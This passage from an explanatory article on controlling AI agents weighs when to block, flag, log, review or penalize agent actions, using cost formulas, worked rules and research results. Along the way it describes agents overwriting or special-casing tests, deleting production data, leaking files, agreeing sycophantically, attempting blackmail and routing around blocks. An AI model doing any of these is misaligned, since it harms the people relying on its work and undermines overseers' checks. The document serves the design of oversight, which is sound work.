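This is the same formula as for logging, with r in place of s, so requiring approval is worthwhile only if reviewers refuse more than half of the prohibited actions. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. At that rate, either allowing or blocking the action would always be better than asking for approval.

Reviewers' mistakes also reduce s. If backups could reverse 80% of the harm but the reviewer recognizes only half the violations, s is 0.4, which is too low for later review to be worthwhile.

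Approval also takes time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a company can't require approval for each action if the agent must act sooner than a competent person could review it. The company then has to either let the agent act without approval or not automate the action.

### Estimating what a review can undo

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* considers reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as fully reversible only if someone has a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

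Many tools don't meet these conditions. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how reversible their actions are. Of the 203 tools that did more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. Sufi also rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. A company should therefore test whether it can undo an action before relying on a label.

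Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, replacing a file with a saved copy removed the agent's edit but erased work that someone had added afterwards. So a review tends to undo less the later it happens, and one within the hour may undo much more than one a week later.

A company can raise s by saving a copy before each destructive action, as *Parallax* (2026) proposes. This works for files and databases that the company controls, but not for an email that the agent has already sent.

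In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that takes reversibility into account. For each action, their program chose the option with the smallest overall downside: running it directly, checking it automatically, trying it in a sandbox or asking for approval. They compared this with a rule that used the same options and the same amount of computing but ranked actions only by how likely they were to fail. Harmful side effects occurred in 7.0% of tasks under the reversibility rule and 14.8% under the failure-only rule. Ranking actions by probability multiplied by consequence reduced this to 5.8%, but sent 12.6% of actions for approval, compared with 8.7% under the reversibility rule.

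When Zhang and colleagues removed the sandbox and approval options, the harmful share rose to 15.5%. They conclude that matching the response to an action's reversibility accounts for most of the improvement. But the options they removed were also the two strongest. They assumed in their simulation that these would prevent 85% and 96% of failures, and real reviewers may prevent far fewer.

### When the law prevents and when it punishes

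Legal systems also have to choose between preventing an act and penalizing it. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the time at which someone intervenes and who intervenes. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives three considerations that decide when to intervene:

- Prevention is better when sanctions would deter few people, because offenders are hard to catch or have too little money to pay. Polluters of a reservoir are hard to identify, so a fence may protect the water better than a fine.
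- Prevention may be cheaper or more expensive than sanctions. A fence costs less than posting police around the reservoir, but a police officer in every car would be an absurdly expensive way to prevent bad driving.
- Later intervention is better when the authorities know less than the people they regulate about which acts are dangerous. If they can't tell which gun owners will threaten someone, it may be best to punish people who brandish a gun instead of banning everyone from carrying one.

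Shavell also compares penalties for an act with penalties for the harm it causes. Suppose an act gives someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. If the law punishes people only when the harm occurs, it deters only those with at least 500 to lose. If it always punishes the act, it also deters people with just 50 to lose.

The same considerations apply to agents. A shop that rents a model can't reduce the model's reward, just as an authority can't fine an offender who has no money, so the shop has to rely on prevention and review. A developer who can penalize the agent should usually penalize it for overwriting the test rather than for the wrong invoice that may follow months later. A company that can't yet tell which edits are harmful should log edits before it writes a rule to block any.

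Unlike a fine, which can deter someone who has never broken the law, a training penalty of any size has no effect on behavior that never appears in training.

### Deciding whether to add a penalty

A penalty is worth adding to the runtime response if the answer to all four of these questions is yes.

A business that uses another company's model usually can't train it. It can report violations to the developer or choose another model, but it has to protect itself with blocks and reviews.

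**Does the behavior occur often enough in training to penalize?** If an agent deletes live data in one attempt out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing an example. Developers can create situations that make the behavior more likely, but the correction may not carry over to different situations, as Anthropic found when correcting blackmail.

**Will the detector stay accurate when the agent trains against it?** Checks on what a program did are usually harder to fool than judgments of how its code reads. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used such checks to subtract a penalty from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule. The trained model committed fewer profitable violations than the original and completed more authorized work. It also still used permitted actions near the boundary. In one pair of tasks, it made 9 outside requests under the stricter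 rules and 17 under the looser ones, and committed no violations. However, every task could be completed within the rules, which isn't true of all real tasks.

**Can the developers keep a second detector out of training?** Otherwise, they can't tell whether the agent has stopped breaking the rule or has learned to evade the detector used in training.

If the company can train the model but has no detector that meets the last two conditions, it should first try to fix the scoring so that the violation no longer earns a reward. It could also use screening, though some cheating may remain.

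### Four worked rules

The table applies the cost comparison to four rules, with c = 2 throughout. All the figures are invented, and a company should replace them with its own.

| Rule and situation | H | B | s | Flag if p is | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deleting production data, no tested backup | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | Never | 0.5% |
| No deleting production data, tested backup | 1,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 2.9% |
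| No overwriting tests, review before release | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 12.5% to 33% | 33% |
| No overwriting tests, immediate release | 20 | 5 | 0.3 | Never | 20% |
| No sending confidential files outside | 500 | 5 | 0 | Never | 1% |
| No flattering agreement with a user's mistake | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Never | 33% |

#### No deleting production data

Production data is the live data a business runs on, such as the shop's orders. The shop should block deletions, preferably by giving the agent a database account that can't delete anything. A person can run the few deletions the business needs. Blocking is best here because a wrong block delays work by minutes, while a wrong deletion could destroy the shop's orders. Given that difference, blocking does less harm overall even if only one deletion in 200 is a mistake.

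A single command can also do a lot of damage. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). The agent also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran.

A developer can also penalize deletions while training the agent on copies of databases, but the shop should keep the block, since even a very low deletion rate is too high for data it can't recover.

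If the shop has a tested backup that can restore deleted orders without losing newer ones, it could allow small deletions and review them the same day. It could also relax the block if deleting expired records were the agent's main job, because each wrong block would then do much more harm. Even then, the agent's account should be able to delete only expired records.

#### No overwriting tests

A block is a hard way to enforce this as a standing rule for all tasks, because programmers often want an agent to update a test. The shop should let the edit run, flag every change to an existing test, and hold the release of the new code until someone has reviewed the change. At that point version control can still restore the test and no customer has received a wrong invoice, so s is high.

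The agent's developer should also penalize overwriting test files. Agents cheat on tests often enough in training to provide examples to penalize, and a program can detect overwriting by comparing the test files before and after each attempt. The penalty should also cover code that special-cases the tests. As a check, the developer should keep a set of tests that the agent hasn't seen and leave their results out of the reward.

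Two facts would change the runtime response. If the shop releases new code automatically, a reviewer may arrive after the invoices have gone out, so blocking becomes the better choice at a p of 20%. In the original invoice task, the programmer had forbidden any change to the test files, which makes p close to 1 and a deny rule the obvious choice.

#### No sending confidential files outside

This rule needs a block, because the shop can't undo the disclosure once someone has received a file. The shop should limit the agent's network access to approved addresses and add a hard deny for any remaining route. OpenAI likewise advises developers of cybersecurity agents to refuse any action that sends data out, and to reserve approval for ambiguous or high-risk actions.

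The same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes, so Anthropic gave its classifier information about whether a repository is public.

Fetching a web page can leak data too, because the agent can put the data in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to records of earlier agent runs. One rule required approval for any action that could send data out once the agent had read something, unless the destination was on an approved list. It would have held all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify in successful attacks. A simpler rule, which required approval only for actions that change something, would have held 18. Catching the other 11 required treating web requests as possible leaks. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule would have produced 1,895 approval requests, and the stricter rule only 9 more.

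A developer can train against leaks by planting fake secrets and checking whether they reach an outside server. This could reduce attempts, but the shop would still need the block.

Prompt review of a leak has some value if the company can make the leaked information useless. For example, it can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it has no such remedy for a leaked customer list.

#### No flattering agreement with a user's mistake

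Suppose the programmer insists that orders from abroad are exempt from tax, and the agent agrees although that claim contradicts the shop's rules. Researchers call this sycophancy. Blocking and individual review are poorly suited to it, because it can occur in any conversation and a detector needs the right answer to recognize it. By the figures in the table, reviewing an answer takes as much time as the average mistake would waste.

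The developer should therefore penalize it in training, using questions with known answers. The user should be right in some of these questions, or the agent may learn to contradict everyone. Wong and colleagues' medical task suggests that this can work. To check the results, the developer can test the agent on a separate set of questions and read a random sample of real conversations.

Higher stakes would call for a different response. If a nurse asks an agent to confirm a drug dose, agreeing with a mistake could kill someone, so a pharmacist should check the dose before anyone gives it. If the company can't train the model, it can test several models on its own questions and choose the one that agrees with mistakes least often.

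### Combining responses

Shavell observes that the law often uses several methods to prevent the same harm. Fire regulations can require sprinklers, which are easy to specify and inspect, but officials can't check every cupboard for oily rags. Liability for damage gives owners a reason to remove the rags themselves, while the regulations also bind owners who couldn't afford to pay for the damage. A company can similarly use fixed rules for AI agents' actions it can define in advance and penalties for behavior that takes too many forms to list.

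#### Blocking and logging

A company should log every action it blocks, since storing the requests takes few resources. The log shows which rules block the most actions, but the company has to audit a random sample to find the mistaken blocks.

#### Blocking in training with a penalty

If developers block a dangerous action during training, they should also penalize the agent for trying it, as the informed shields did. Attempts at the task that began with a forbidden request must earn less total reward than honest ones, so developers should check the size of the penalty against the agent's actual scores.

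A successful penalty also changes what the company should do at runtime. In the first section's example, precision fell from 31% to 4% when violations became ten times rarer. When p is 4%, an alarm about an overwritten test no longer justifies a review that costs 2, so the company should stop reviewing every such alarm and review a random sample instead. But 4% is still well above the 1% threshold for sending confidential files, so it should keep blocking those.

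#### Flagging first and blocking later

A company can try out a new detector by logging its alarms, then use the thresholds to decide when to start blocking. Suppose it reviews 100 alarms about overwritten tests and finds that 50 are correct. The 95% confidence interval for p is about 40% to 60%, which is above the 33% threshold, so the company can start blocking. If only 40 are correct, the interval is about 30% to 50%, which includes 33%, so the company should review more alarms first. It should also check each kind of alarm separately, because a detector may flag deleted tests correctly but also flag renamed ones by mistake.

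The company should block irreversible actions at first and loosen the rule later. It can run the blocked actions on a disposable copy of the system and then permit the types that prove harmless.

#### Grading responses by severity

*AgentLTL* (2026) uses one set of rules to measure, enforce and train an agent's behavior. Each rule has one of four severity levels:

- The strictest level refuses the action and ends the run.
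- The next level refuses the action and lets the agent correct itself, but ends the run after a set number of attempts.
- A milder level refuses the action with a warning, but runs it if the agent's next request is exactly the same.
- The mildest level lets the action run and logs a warning.

Treating a repeated request as a deliberate override may be reasonable for a reversible edit. It would be a bad way to protect confidential files, because an agent could get access by trying again. A developer who uses the same rules for training and measurement has no independent check.

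### Objections to the cost comparison

#### Nobody knows the probabilities

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

But a company only needs to know whether p is above or below a threshold. If blocking is the better choice above 33%, it is the better choice at both 60% and 90%. The company can estimate p from the share of reviewed alarms that were correct, without treating the detector's score as a probability. The 2018 paper describes a similar solution that sets thresholds from measured error rates.

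An agent's confidence in its own work is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it referred a decision to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual average of 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate was anywhere from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

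Companies can also set a response for each type of action instead of estimating p every time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example policy based on the kind of action, its monetary value and whether the instruction came from the user or from material the agent had retrieved. Of the 84 combinations, the policy allows 7, sends 42 for review and denies 35. Such a policy is easy to apply, but a company should count how many real actions fall into each group before adopting it, or the reviewers may have far too much to read.

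#### The costs are guesses too

People disagree about how bad an action is. Turan had a language model judge 125 agent actions from the viewpoints of three imaginary reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one considered only 45 safe. Turan also counted allowing one of the worst actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Under that weighting, the policy that scored best was to send almost every action to a person.

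A company can deal with this by trying several values and checking whether the answer changes. For a rule against deleting production data without a backup, raising H from 100 to 10,000 lowers the blocking threshold from 4.8% to 0.05%. If about one in ten of the agent's deletions would be a mistake, blocking is the better choice at either value. If the answer does change, the company knows which value it needs to estimate more carefully.

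Expected costs are also a poor guide to disasters. A small chance of losing every order may have the same expected cost as many small mistakes, but only losing every order can put the shop out of business. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents built on the same model can all fail at once, so a bank with a thousand agents can't count on their errors averaging out. For harm that a company couldn't survive, it should set a maximum probability and block any action more likely than that to cause the harm, even if this costs more on average.

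The formula can also overstate the downside of blocking. It counts only the harm that a correct block prevents, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a case in which fixed checks also helped agents finish their tasks. The checks stopped changes that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible.

#### Agents adapt to blocks

The formula also assumes that a blocked violation does no harm. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some agents find another unsafe route after being blocked, so blocking individual actions doesn't guarantee that the whole task is safe.

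The comparison can include this. Let a be the share of blocked violations that the agent carries out another way without anyone noticing. Blocking then costs

(1 − p)B + paH

With the original figures, blocking is cheaper than reviewing when p is above 3 / (9 − 20a), where a is the share of blocks the agent gets around. The threshold is 33% if a is 0, 43% if the agent gets around one block in ten, and 60% if it gets around one in five. At three in ten, reviewing is cheaper for any p below 1. An overwritten test that appears in a log may do less harm than a special-cased function that nobody sees.

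The company can lower *a* by closing every route to an effect, as the deny rule and the sandbox together do for the tests folder. It can estimate *a* by taking a sample of sessions and reading each one from the first refusal to the end. When the harm is irreversible, allowing the action is no better than using a block that the agent can get around, so the company should remove the capability if it can.

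#### Reviewers have limited time

The formula treats c as fixed, but each extra review leaves less time for the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

When there are more flags than reviewers can handle, they should start with the actions that have the highest psH, the expected saving from a review. If there is a 50% chance that the agent overwrote a test, a review saves an expected 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8. If there is a 2% chance that it deleted production data that had a tested backup, a review saves an expected 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18. The reviewer should check the possible deletion first, even though it is much less likely to be a violation.
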